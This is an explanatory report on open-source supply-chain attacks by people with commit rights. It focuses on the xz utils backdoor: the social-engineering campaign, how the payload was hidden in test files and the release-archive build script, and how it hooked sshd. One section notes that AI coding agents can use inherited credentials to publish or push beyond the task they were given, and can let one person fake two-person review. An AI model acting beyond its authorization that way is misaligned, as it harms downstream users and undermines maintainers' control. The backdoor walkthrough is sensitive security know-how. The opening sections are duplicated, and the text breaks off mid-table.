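# Malicious changes made with legitimate commit rights in open-source software, and what AI agents should check

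## What does commit access allow its holder to do?

Anyone may read, copy and reuse the source code of open-source software, and anyone may propose a change to it. In most projects, though, only a handful of people can put a change into the official copy without someone else accepting it. This ability is called commit access, or write access, and its holders usually include the maintainers, the people who run the project. Their changes can affect a lot of other software. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components, and some of the most widely used components depend on one unpaid volunteer.

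Some of the best-known attacks on open-source software came from people with legitimate commit access. A co-maintainer of xz utils, a set of compression tools used across Linux systems, planted a backdoor, which is hidden code that gives its author access to other people's machines. It was discovered in 2024. In 2022, the maintainers of colors.js and node-ipc, two JavaScript packages, sabotaged their own work.

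### From a laptop to a stranger's server

Suppose a developer wants to fix a bug in a small library that reads dates. The project's code is kept in a repository, which stores every file and the history of its changes, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. The developer copies the repository to a laptop, edits two lines and records the edit as a commit, which bundles the change with a message, a time and an author's name. The commit exists only on the laptop until the developer pushes it, which means sending it to the shared repository.

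Someone with commit access can normally push changes straight to the main branch, the line of development from which the project makes its releases. Anyone else has to open a pull request, a proposed change that someone with commit access reviews and then merges or rejects. A project can also require review of its own maintainers' changes with a setting called branch protection, but this requires a second person to do the review, and many small projects don't have one.

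Most users never take code from the repository itself. When a maintainer releases a new version, they publish an archive of source files, often called a tarball. The archive often differs from the repository because the tools that prepare it add files. Such differences are normal, according to Przymus and Durieux, but they make malicious code easier to hide. Part of the xz backdoor was in the release archives but not in the repository.

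Many programming languages also have a package registry, a service from which other people's programs download published packages. JavaScript's main registry is npm. Uploading to a registry is separate from pushing to a repository, so the published package can differ from the source code in the repository. The security specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) gives the example of event-stream, an npm package that came to depend on a smaller, innocuous-looking one. The attacker who controlled the smaller package published a malicious version of it without making any matching change to its source code.

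Users notice the last step least. Hardly anybody installs a date library on purpose. The library is a dependency of a web framework, so whoever installs the framework gets the library as well. Developers often accept a range of versions of a dependency instead of one exact version, in which case the next installation or rebuild fetches the newest release without anyone choosing to update. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives an example in which an adversary inserts code into the repository of an invented library, libFoo, and any product that compiles libFoo then contains that code. The two edited lines can be running on the servers of downstream users within hours, and those users may never have heard of the library.

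### Four powers under one name

Changing the code, making a release, publishing to a registry, and administering the project are separate powers, and in principle four different people could hold them. The administrator decides who gets an account, which address receives security reports, and who controls the website.

In practice the tools bundle them. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* ranks five roles, from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin. The lowest role that carries each power is:

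| Power | What it covers on GitHub | Lowest role |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the code | Pushing commits, approving and merging pull requests | Write |
| Cutting a release | Creating and editing releases | Write |
| Publishing | Publishing packages to GitHub's own registry | Write |
| Administering | Managing people's access, repository settings and branch protection | Admin |

On GitHub, a person with the Write role can edit code and, by default, also issue releases and publish packages. They can also edit workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in the repository, and replace the secrets, or stored keys, that those scripts use. Branch protection limits what they can change, because pushing to a protected branch requires the Maintain role. It is much less effective against an administrator. SLSA describes an administrator who turns the protection off,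 pushes a change, and turns it back on to hide what they did.

Commit access does not automatically include permission to publish to an outside registry such as npm, which keeps its own accounts. Maintainers can remove someone's commit access and forget that the same person can still publish. Even on GitHub, anyone who has the private half of a deploy key, which opens a single repository, can keep using it after leaving the organization.

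A small project usually gives all four powers to one person because it has only one developer. In xz utils, a single developer had maintained the code, reviewed changes, made the releases and dealt with users. Przymus and Durieux traced how most of this work passed to the newcomer who later planted the backdoor, along with ownership of the project's GitHub organization, its contact address and its website. Such a person holds more power than the term "commit access" suggests. Because they also make the releases, they can ship code that was never in the public history, where others can read every pushed change.

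### Whose hand is on the keyboard

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of attacks on open-source packages, describes attackers who use weak or stolen passwords and access tokens to commit malicious code or publish malicious versions.

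## What does commit access allow its holder to do?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and reuse. Anyone may also propose a change, but in most projects only a handful of people can put a change into the official copy without someone else accepting it. This ability is called commit access, or write access, and its holders usually include the maintainers, who run the project. Their changes can affect many other programs. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components, and some of the most widely used components depend on a single volunteer.

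Some of the best-known attacks on open-source software came from people who held commit access legitimately. In 2024, a co-maintainer of xz utils, compression tools that many Linux systems rely on, was found to have planted a backdoor, which is hidden code that gives its author access to other people's machines. In 2022, the maintainers of two JavaScript packages, colors.js and node-ipc, sabotaged their own work.

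### From a laptop to a stranger's server

Suppose a developer wants to fix a bug in a small library that reads dates. The project's code is kept in a repository, which stores every file and the history of its changes, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. The developer copies the repository to a laptop, edits two lines and records the edit as a commit, which bundles the change with a message, a time and an author's name. The commit exists only on the laptop until the developer pushes it, which means sending it to the shared repository.

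A developer with commit access can normally push changes straight to the main branch, the line of development from which the project makes its releases. Anyone else has to open a pull request, a proposed change that someone with commit access reviews and then either merges into the project or rejects. A project can also require review of its own maintainers' changes, through a setting that GitHub calls branch protection, but this needs a second person to do the review, and many small projects don't have one.

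Most users get code through releases rather than from the repository itself. To make a release, a maintainer declares the current state of the repository to be a new version and publishes an archive of source files, often called a tarball. The archive often differs from the repository because the tools that prepare it add files. Przymus and Durieux call such differences normal. The differences are also a good place to hide malicious code, and part of the xz backdoor was in the release archives but not in the repository.

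Many programming languages also have a package registry, a service from which other people's programs download published packages. JavaScript's main registry is npm. Uploading to a registry is separate from pushing, so the published package can differ from the source code in the repository. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a security specification, gives the example of event-stream, an npm package that depended on a smaller, innocuous-looking one. The attacker who controlled the smaller package published a malicious version of it without making a matching change to its source code.

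Users notice the last leg least. Few people choose to install a date library. They get it as a dependency, because they installed a web framework that needs it. Developers often accept a range of versions of a dependency instead of one exact version, in which case the next installation or rebuild fetches the newest release without anyone choosing to update. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives an example with an invented library, libFoo, in which an adversary inserts code into libFoo's repository and a product that compiles libFoo then contains that code. The two edited lines can be running within hours on the servers of downstream users, the people at the end of this chain, who may never have heard of the library.

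### Four powers under one name

Changing the code, cutting a release, and publishing to a registry are separate powers. Administering the project is a fourth, which includes deciding who gets an account, which address receives security reports, and who controls the website. In principle, a different person could hold each power.

In practice the tools bundle them. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* ranks five roles, from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin. The lowest role that carries each power is:

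| Power | What it covers on GitHub | Lowest role |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the code | Pushing commits, approving and merging pull requests | Write |
| Cutting a release | Creating and editing releases | Write |
| Publishing | Publishing packages to GitHub's own registry | Write |
| Administering | Managing people's access, repository settings and branch protection | Admin |

On GitHub, a person given the Write role to edit code can, by default, also issue releases and publish packages. They can edit the project's workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in the repository) and replace the secrets (stored keys) that those scripts use. Branch protection limits what they can do, since pushing to a protected branch requires at least the Maintain role. It is much less effective against an administrator. SLSA describes one who turns the protection off, pushes a change,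 and turns it back on to hide what they did.

Commit access does not cover accounts on outside registries such as npm, which keeps its own. A project can remove someone's commit access and forget that the same person can still publish packages. On GitHub, anyone who has the private half of a deploy key, which gives access to a single repository, can also keep using it after leaving the organization.

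A small project usually gives all four powers to one person because it has only one maintainer. In xz utils, a single developer had handled the code, reviews, releases and communication with users. Przymus and Durieux traced how most of this work passed to the newcomer who later planted the backdoor, along with control of the project's GitHub organization, contact address and website. The term "commit access" therefore understates what such a person can do. Pushed changes normally stay in a public history where others may read them, but whoever makes the releases can also ship code that was never in that history.

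### Three routes for a malicious change

Attackers often use stolen credentials. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of attacks on open-source packages, describes attackers who commit code or publish versions using weak or stolen passwords and access tokens. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) ranks distributing malware as a maintainer, for example through a hijacked account, second after typosquatting, which is uploading a malicious package under a name that resembles a popular one.

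An outsider can also open a pull request that looks like an ordinary contribution and hope that a maintainer merges it. The harmful part may be a subtle bug, or the attacker may use special Unicode characters that make the code look different on the screen from what the computer will run. Stopping this attack depends on the reviewer, and SLSA states that it currently has no remedy for a reviewer who is deceived or who approves without reading.

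The remaining route is misuse by a rightful holder, as with xz utils, colors.js and node-ipc. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* mentions two ways this can happen. A maintainer may have a change of ethos, as in protestware, which is software that its maintainer alters to make a political or personal protest. Or an attacker may gain commit rights through social engineering, which means manipulating people instead of breaking technical protections.

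The xz utils case can reasonably be treated alongside those of maintainers who deliberately harmed their own users, because defences against account theft would not have caught it. The existing maintainer knowingly gave the account access, and the person behind it was the same one who had done the earlier work. A stronger password or a second login factor would have confirmed that the right person was pushing changes. The case does have something in common with theft, since the position was won by deceit and so arguably was never rightful.

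All of these routes use somebody's account. An attacker can also bypass accounts, as when intruders compromised the server that hosted the source code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious commits. That is a server security problem and raises different questions.

### Permission and authorization

Permission is what the access system lets an account do, while authorization is what the people entitled to decide have agreed the account may be used for. In one of the real attacks that SLSA lists, a contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. The push succeeded because the account had permission, but the change was unauthorized because nobody entitled to decide for SushiSwap had agreed to it.

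SLSA (2025) extended its specification to threats of this kind in version 1.2, which added requirements for how projects write, review and manage source code. The specification describes cases in which an "authorized individual introduces an unauthorized change". In this report's terms, the individual has permission but the change lacks authorization.

A project writes rules so that a machine can enforce its decisions, but even careful rules can fail to match those decisions. In a second example from SLSA, a project requires two people to review every change except changes to documentation, which it defines as files whose names end in ".md". An attacker submits a malicious program named help.md. The change satisfies every rule the project wrote, even though nobody agreed to it.

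The distinction is harder to apply when one person is the whole project. The contractor in the SushiSwap case could have asked somebody. A sole maintainer who pushes a harmful change is also the person entitled to decide on changes, at least under the project's own arrangements. SLSA lists this separately, as a malicious producer, and says that its controls cannot directly mitigate it. Users have to find some other basis for trust, which SLSA calls a judgement call. The definition leaves open whether a maintainer's own consent can authorize harm to downstream users.

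### How AI agents come to hold write access

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools. In programming, it edits files, runs commands and pushes commits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues counted commits in 1,226 established projects from June 2025 to August 2026. Five agents had left their signatures on about 170,000 of some 2.8 million commits, or 6%, and more than four fifths of those came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The true share is probably higher, since developers can switch the signatures off. The count does not show how many of these agents could push on their own, because a person may have merged an agent's commit through a pull request.

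The simplest way for an agent to get write access is to use a developer's credentials. The developer starts the agent in a terminal, the agent runs the same push command the developer would, and Git, the program that manages the repository, supplies the login stored on the machine. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) documents a project in which language models wrote all the code for a computer-checked proof in quantum complexity theory. Of its 2,778 commits, 2,314 (83.3%) are listed under human accounts, and 1,990 of these don't mention an agent. The early sessions had run in the developers' terminals and inherited the machines' Git credentials. The pattern appears in other projects too. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, and a search for its bot account found only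 3.3% of them.

An agent that works this way can do whatever the stored logins can do. If a maintainer asks it to correct a typo, it may also be able to create and publish a release, although it is authorized only to correct the typo. Some tools ask a person to approve certain actions. Copilot CLI, GitHub's agent for the terminal, asks before it modifies files or runs commands that may be dangerous, but the user can turn off all of these prompts in advance. Salmon (2026), in *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks*, reports that the security company UpGuard analyzed more than 18,000 agent configuration files and found that nearly 20% let the agent save changes to the main repository without human review. UpGuard sells products that look for such settings, and a setting in a file does not prove that an agent ever used it.

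Giving an agent its own bot account makes it clearer who did what. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the Copilot cloud agent commits under its own name and lists the person who set the task as co-author. It can push to only one branch, and never directly to the main one. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) quotes GitHub's documentation as saying that this agent also cannot approve or merge a pull request. As documented, then, it has less than commit access, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) likens it to an outside contributor, whose changes trigger no workflows until a human approves. The same announcement, from March 2026, introduced a setting that lets administrators skip that approval. GitHub's separate Copilot app also has a feature called agent merge, with which the agent fixes whatever is blocking a pull request and merges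 it as soon as GitHub allows. What a bot account can do therefore depends largely on which options somebody has turned on.

An agent can also run inside an automated workflow. In the example in Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a workflow with permission to write to the repository starts whenever somebody mentions @claude in a comment on an issue or pull request. The software first checks that the commenter has write access. A workflow can also start on a schedule, in which case the software skips this check because nobody has made a request. GitHub still attributes the scheduled run to a user, usually whoever last edited the schedule. GitHub also offers a stricter design called Agentic Workflows, in which the agent can only read and propose changes, and a separate job with narrow permissions applies them.

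A bot with write access can also help a committer get around two-person review. SLSA warns that someone who controls both a personal account and a robot account can submit a change through one and approve it with the other. The record then shows two parties to the review, although only one person has looked at the code.

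## How did the xz attacker obtain commit rights?

Software archives and the Linux kernel commonly use the xz utils file format. Lasse Collin designed it with some help between 2005 and 2008, and has maintained the software without pay since 2009. The project's website, Tukaani, lists half a dozen people who were active around 2005 to 2007, but by 2021 Collin was doing nearly everything alone.

Contributors emailed patches, which are text files that describe changes to the code, to a public mailing list, and Collin applied the ones he approved. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) uses public emails and commits to reconstruct what happened after a newcomer called "Jia Tan" joined the list. Jia Tan's first patch, sent on 29 October 2021, only added a small settings file for text editors. The second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem in how the software was built. More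 patches followed, and Cox finds nothing wrong with them even in retrospect. On 7 February 2022 Collin merged the first commit that named Jia Tan as its author.

Jia Tan had a public record as an active programmer. According to *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, on the security company Kaspersky's site Securelist, Jia Tan opened the GitHub account JiaT75 in January 2021 and went on to write more than 500 patches for several projects. James (2024) noted on a Fedora mailing list that Jia Tan had also contributed to libarchive, a library for reading archive files, until November 2021.

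### Two strangers complain

On 19 April 2022 Jia Tan sent another patch. Within days someone called Jigar Kumar complained that nobody had merged it. Cox dates the first complaint to 22 April, but Kumar's first two messages are dated 27 and 28 April in the email headers that Securelist reproduces. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote. The complaint was unfair to Collin, who had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches.

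On 19 May a second stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether the Java version of xz, which Collin also ran, still had a maintainer. The question was reasonable, since Ens had asked something a week earlier and received no answer. Collin apologized the same day and wrote that his resources were too limited, and that Jia Tan had been helping him off-list and might have a bigger role in the future.

The tone then got worse. Kumar complained about the patch again on 27 May. On 7 June, Kumar joined the Java discussion, told Ens that nothing would progress "until there is new maintainer", and accused Collin of having lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues and other things had limited his ability to care. He reminded the list that xz was an "unpaid hobby project" and again mentioned a possible role for Jia Tan.

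Both strangers kept pressing Collin. On 14 June Kumar told him that he was choking his own repository and asked why he should wait for the next major version before changing maintainer. A week later Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health and used it to argue that he should know his limits, that the community wanted more, and that he could hand over either the main version or the Java one. On 22 June Kumar asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that some change in maintainership was under way.

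Cox concludes that the campaign worked, but it is harder to say how much difference it made. Collin first raised a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, in answer to a polite question and before the harshest messages arrived. In another email, which the forum user Thorned_Rose quotes, he wrote that he had long thought about finding a co-maintainer, but that they would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest in the project. Jia Tan had spent months appearing to have all three. The campaign probably sped up a decision that Collin was already leaning towards. His private exchanges with Jia Tan might show how much it influenced him, but they are not public.

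Collin's decision was also conventional. People advise overloaded maintainers to take on a co-maintainer and not to hold up work because they lack the time to vet everything in detail, and Collin had tried to do that. The developer Russ Allbery called the outcome a sad irony, and Lucas (2024) agreed with him on a Debian mailing list, in *Validating tarballs against git repositories*.

### Were Kumar and Ens real people?

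The accounts that pressured the xz maintainer were probably sockpuppets, false identities that make one person's view look like independent support. Most investigators believe this, though nobody has proved it. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in data breaches. An address used for years usually leaves some trace.

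Kumar used Proton Mail, where accounts have encryption keys with a creation date. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that the keys for the accounts it examined were created on the day of the user's first post or a few days before. This suggests that the accounts were new, but it isn't conclusive, because a user can generate a new key for an old address.

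Securelist also noticed that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens used free email providers, had addresses that follow a similar pattern, and made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. The mistakes alone are weak evidence, since many people on international mailing lists write in a second language.

Kumar and Ens wrote a few messages and then stopped, but that doesn't prove much either. Przymus and Durieux found that eight new people joined the list during this period, in addition to 29 who had been active before, and that six of the eight wrote only during the period. Some may just have had a question. Kumar and Ens are more suspicious because of what they asked for. They had no other visible interests, turned up within weeks of each other in a small compression project, took up each other's complaints, and called for the same change of personnel. According to The Intercept, Ens then went quiet for almost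 two years and came back around the time most of the backdoor code was added.

Molly, a system administrator at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The Intercept that the accounts fit the pattern of sockpuppet networks on social media, but that it could still be a coincidence. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts.

### How the project changed hands

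No single email or announcement handed xz to Jia Tan. Cox's timeline shows a series of small steps, most of them ordinary for a new co-maintainer:

| Date | Step | What it gave Jia Tan |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2022 | Jia Tan posts the plan for version 5.4.0 | A public voice for the project |
| 28 October 2022 | Jia Tan becomes a member of its GitHub organization | No special access yet, but a necessary step towards it |
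| 30 November 2022 | Collin replaces his personal address for bug reports with a shared one | Copies of incoming reports |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges a batch of commits directly | Commit access, by this date at the latest |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan tags and builds version 5.4.2 | Control over the contents of a release archive |
| 20 March 2023 | Jia Tan changes the contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service | Bug reports from Google |
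| 19 January 2024 | Jia Tan moves the project's website to GitHub | Control over the web page |

The public record doesn't show when Collin granted commit access. The merges of 30 December only prove that Jia Tan had it by then.

Przymus and Durieux date some of the steps differently from Cox. They put Jia Tan's first release on 13 December 2022, three months earlier than Cox does. Cox has Collin building version 5.4.1 on 11 January 2023, while Przymus and Durieux have Jia Tan starting to announce releases on the mailing list that day. Perhaps different people built and announced releases that winter. An earlier first release would mean more archives to distrust. The signatures can be used to check who made each archive, since Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, states that he and Jia Tan each signed the archives they had made.

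The accounts of the move to GitHub also conflict. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan created the GitHub organization and the repository on 12 December 2022, and so owned them from the start. Cox writes that Jia Tan joined the organization in October, which implies that it already existed. An owner has administrator powers that an ordinary member lacks, so the accounts differ on how much control Collin gave away and how much Jia Tan set up. Cox also describes Collin sharing his contact address, whereas Przymus and Durieux describe Jia Tan replacing it with a personal address in a GitHub bug report template. These may well be two separate changes.

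Collin says Jia Tan had access only to what was on GitHub, including the subdomain xz.tukaani.org, and never to the main tukaani.org website or the repositories there. This later helped Collin move the project back to addresses he controlled, but it did little to protect users before then because GitHub had become the project's official home.

Collin remained an active maintainer while Jia Tan was committing changes. After the attack, he reviewed the commits from this period one by one, and his notes, which Tukaani publishes, describe a fair amount of friction between them. He fixed a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests and reverted another change a few days after it went in. He still considers some of Jia Tan's additions useless, but wrote that "he kept insisting on them so eventually I gave in". Collin judged most of the commits to be sound, and some of the large ones from early 2024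 were genuine improvements that Jia Tan had written at his request. Collin still trusted Jia Tan on 20 March 2024, nine days before the backdoor became public, when he named him as "the other maintainer" of the kernel's version of xz in a patch to the Linux kernel's *MAINTAINERS* list.

### More documentation than code

Przymus and Durieux tried to measure what Jia Tan had done during this time. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. They labelled the interactions by hand, then used a program to sort 91,263 changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations.

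One analysis divides the attack into five phases. The first began in October 2021 with simple patches and with reviews of other people's code, which Jia Tan did reasonably well. The second, which included the pressure campaign, started in early 2022, when Collin accepted the first commit. The project seemed to be recovering in those months, as commits that thanked somebody for helping reached 65, against a median of 16 a year before. The third began with the move to GitHub in December 2022, after which Jia Tan became the main contributor, answered most users and announced new versions.

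The fourth phase dates from June 2023, when an account called Hans Jansen supplied a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether this was part of the plan. They also noticed that the user whose request prompted the website move lacked the credible history that most other participants had. Their last phase starts on 22 January 2024 with what they call the first backdoor commit. Cox dates the start of the attack to 23 February, when Jia Tan added the hidden code itself. The dates probably differ because, according to Collin's notes, a January commit was the first to prepare for the backdoor.

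Across all the phases, Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than source code. Such work takes little effort, attracts little scrutiny, and keeps a contributor's name appearing regularly in the project's history. Jia Tan also seems to have automated some of it. Przymus and Durieux found signs of a grammar checker, and they suspect machine translation or copying from other projects, because one person was unlikely to know so many languages.

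The measure counts changed lines, and a small update to a program's messages can alter many lines in every translation file, so it reflects volume more than effort. It also doesn't show which contributions persuaded Collin. His notes and emails suggest that code mattered a good deal, since he discussed it with Jia Tan at length and asked for more of it.

The two accounts of the translations also differ in tone. Przymus and Durieux say Jia Tan displaced the established process against Collin's wishes. Collin recalls agreeing to one such shortcut in a rush before a release and having mixed feelings about another. He later checked the translation files and found them in order. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that hindsight may affect their interpretation and that they had no access to private conversations.

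### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind the name Jia Tan. Richard Jones of Red Hat wrote, in the message that James was answering, that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real names. The only public clue to a location that Securelist found was a Singapore internet address that Jia Tan may have used for the project's chat on 29 March 2024. The address belonged to a VPN, which relays its customers' traffic so that it appears to come from somewhere else.

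The time zones on Jia Tan's commits are weak evidence of who he worked for. Every commit records the time zone set on the author's computer, and a few of Jia Tan's carried the offsets +0200 and +0300. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) at first suspected that these marked visits to an intelligence agency, in a passage that Hess (2024) quoted in a reply under the same title. Two days after that reply, Colomar corrected the analysis, saying that some of the recent +0200 stamps had probably appeared when Jia Tan reapplied Collin's commits with an option that copies the original date. Collin added that Jia Tan had put one of the suspected commits in his name by agreement, because he had done much of the work. The moderator of the security mailing list at Openwall (2024) also remarked that anyone can fake a time zone.

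The time of day of Jia Tan's commits is a slightly better clue. The malicious commits of February and March 2024 fell well outside the account's usual working hours. Securelist guesses that a second person was using the account, that the usual person was in a hurry, or that a team ran the account and some of its members worked separately.

Securelist also considers three explanations. A small team may have planned the attack from the start, one person may have played all the parts, or Jia Tan may have been a genuine contributor who earned the position honestly and whom others won over in early 2024. In the third, Kumar and Ens merely happened to complain two years earlier. The earlier commits are sound, which fits an honest contributor but also a patient attacker. The third explanation also requires Kumar and Ens to have been real people whose addresses only looked disposable, and it has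 to account for why an honest contributor of several years left no trace of a life outside the code. The first two are therefore more plausible, and the public evidence doesn't show which of them is right. XZ Utils now attributes the backdoor in its list of authors to Jia Tan "and the team behind him", but gives no reason for thinking that there was a team.

Many people suspect a government because the attack took patience and skill. In 2024, Molly told The Intercept that nothing yet indicated whether a state, a hacking group or a lone developer was responsible. Mastronardi (2026) writes in *Half a Second*, a book about the case last updated in July 2026, that the attacker has never been identified and argues that they may never be. Collin has been writing an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but his website still described it as unfinished in August 2026.

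## How was the xz backdoor hidden, and how was it found?

Jia Tan's backdoor targeted a different program, OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers over a network. Its server program, sshd, handles incoming logins and has full control of the machine it runs on. The backdoor let the holder of one secret key run commands on the machine without logging in, and Jia Tan did not have to change OpenSSH's own code to add it.

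### Why a login server loads a compression library

OpenSSH does not use xz. The connection came from Linux distributions, which assemble open-source packages into complete systems. Debian, Fedora and several others modify sshd so that, once ready, it notifies systemd, the program that starts and supervises a machine's services. Their sshd does this with a function from systemd's library, libsystemd. The same library also reads system logs, which may be compressed, as the systemd developer bluca (2024) explained in a discussion of *A backdoor in xz* on the news site LWN. libsystemd therefore needed xz's library, liblzma.

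When a program starts, Linux loads the libraries the program needs, and then the libraries that those need. This is why sshd loaded liblzma even though it had no use for compressed logs. A library's code runs with all the privileges of the program that loads it.

The distributions could have avoided this by writing their own code to send the message to systemd, which is one short text sent to a local address. The systemd developer Lennart Poettering wrote that he tells people to do this instead of linking to libsystemd, in a comment that Solar Designer (2024) quoted on the oss-security mailing list. OpenSSH's own developers had no interest in systemd, according to cjwatson (2024) in the LWN discussion, so distributions that wanted the message maintained their own modifications. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not modify sshd, so it never loaded liblzma on those systems.

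### Code that runs at startup

The backdoor also had to run inside sshd without sshd calling any compression function, which a feature called GNU indirect function (ifunc) made possible. Ifunc lets a programmer write several versions of a function and add a small piece of code, the resolver, that picks the version best suited to the machine's processor. The speed improvement that the Hans Jansen account supplied in June 2023 used ifunc for xz's checksum calculations. Collin reworked the final patch and Jia Tan merged it.

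A resolver was useful because it runs very early. A program finds its libraries' functions through a table of memory addresses, and anyone who can change an address can send the program to different code. Many systems therefore fill in the whole table at startup and then make it read-only. Resolvers run while the table is still being filled. Cox explains in *The xz attack shell script* (2024), a companion to his timeline, that this protection ensured that a malicious resolver would run while it could still edit the table.

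The project later dropped ifunc because the speed gain was too small to justify the complexity. Its release notes, which Stivanin copied into an openSUSE update request, stress that security was not the reason.

In July 2023 Jia Tan asked Google to turn ifunc off when its OSS-Fuzz service tested xz. The stated reason, that ifunc did not work with the service's memory checks, was correct. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a bot labelled the request "ready to merge" because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz with a history of contributions. Google approved it quickly. The change made OSS-Fuzz less likely to detect anything hidden behind ifunc.

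### Inert pieces in the repository

Compiled malicious code would have looked odd among readable source files, so Jia Tan hid it in test files. Testing a compression library requires damaged and unusual files, which people cannot read as text. According to a note in xz's test directory, written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the files had been made by hand, byte by byte, and had no better "source code" than the files themselves.

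On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several more test files, two of which contained the backdoor. The first was presented as a corrupt file and correctly described as damaged in the middle. The damage was swapped byte values, and swapping them back produced a short script. The second, presented as a large valid file, held a longer script and the compiled backdoor, broken up and scrambled.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, remarked that no test in that release used the files. But according to Collin's review notes on Tukaani, the test program automatically tries to decompress every file in the directory whose name matches a pattern, so a contributor can add a test by only adding a file. A reviewer who knew this would have had less reason to be suspicious.

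The repository contained these files but never the trigger code, so anyone who built xz from it got a clean library. Collin, writing as Larhzu, calls the files harmless without that code.

### The release archive put them together

Before compiling xz, a packager runs a script that examines the machine and decides how to build the software. Developers generate this script with standard tools and usually include it and its helper files only in the release archive. One helper, build-to-host.m4, comes from a widely shared collection of code. Jia Tan put an altered copy in the archives of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. It had a higher version number, a newer copyright year and a few cryptic lines, changes that would have looked plausible to anyone who compared it with the original.

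The build then went as follows:

1. The altered helper searched the test files for a hidden marker, found the "corrupt" file, unscrambled it and ran the short script inside.
2. The short script extracted the longer script from the second test file and ran that.
3. The longer script stopped unless the build met several conditions. It had to be for Linux on ordinary 64-bit Intel or AMD processors, use the GNU compiler and have ifunc turned on. It also had to be producing a package in the format of Debian or of Red Hat's family of distributions.
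4. If everything matched, the script added lines in scattered places to the build instructions. These made the compiled backdoor part of liblzma and connected it to the ifunc resolver.

Freund thought the condition about packages was probably meant to hinder investigators. A programmer who downloaded the archive and compiled it at home would have got a clean library.

GitHub automatically generates an archive of the repository's contents for every release. The xz maintainers also uploaded four digitally signed archives, and only these contained the altered helper. Checking the signatures would not have exposed the change, because Jia Tan had made and signed the archives as a legitimate maintainer.

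Jia Tan also added build-to-host.m4 to the list of files that the repository ignores, a step that Lins and colleagues describe as essential preparation. Collin writes in his notes that the entry is correct, because the standard tools create the file on every developer's machine. Both can be right, since the entry was proper housekeeping and also kept the altered copy out of the repository.

Przymus and Durieux conclude that Jia Tan does not seem to have exploited write access in the attack, and instead used the position of maintainer to make a malicious release. This is right about the trigger but too broad, because Jia Tan used commit access to put the test files in the repository. In principle, release access would have been enough, but each extra file in the archive would have been another difference from the repository that somebody could notice. Commit access let Jia Tan store most of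 the attack in the public repository, where it looked like ordinary test material, and add only a small part to the archive.

Collin also checked the archives that Jia Tan had made earlier, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and found nothing malicious. Collin had made the 5.4.2 archive himself, although Jia Tan had signed that version's tag in the repository. So Jia Tan's control over archives began somewhat later than Cox's timeline suggests.

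Collin had questioned one of these archives, 5.4.5, before its release because its files had the wrong ownership data. Jia Tan would not admit to what looked like a simple mistake. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found no other problem and let the release go ahead.

### What the key holder could do

On an affected machine, the backdoor ran each time sshd started. It first checked that the program was sshd, that nobody had started it from an ordinary terminal session, and that no common debugging tool was monitoring it. Then it waited for the system to look up the address of RSA_public_decrypt and replaced that address with the address of its own code. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the software-analysis company Binarly, lists two more functions that the backdoor could redirect.

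RSA_public_decrypt checks a digital signature when somebody logs in with an RSA key, a common kind of login key. The person connecting supplies the public key or certificate, so an attacker could hide a message in it. The replacement function looked for such a message and checked whether it came from the holder of a particular private key. If it did, the function ran the command in the message with full administrator rights before the login had finished. Otherwise, the login apparently continued as normal. Przymus and Durieux also describe an ability to log in with any password.

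Only someone with the private key could use the backdoor, so a rival who discovered it could not have taken it over. Its owner could have used it on selected machines without opening them to everyone else.

### Eight commits and their cover stories

Przymus and Durieux report that the later review confirmed eight malicious commits. Collin gives the same number for the commits that he would have had to drop to remove the malicious files from the repository's history. His notes appear to mark eight as part of the backdoor without counting the one that disabled a security feature called Landlock, in which case there were nine harmful commits. All of them date from 2024, and each came with an ordinary explanation:

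| Date | Stated purpose | Actual role |
|---|---|---|
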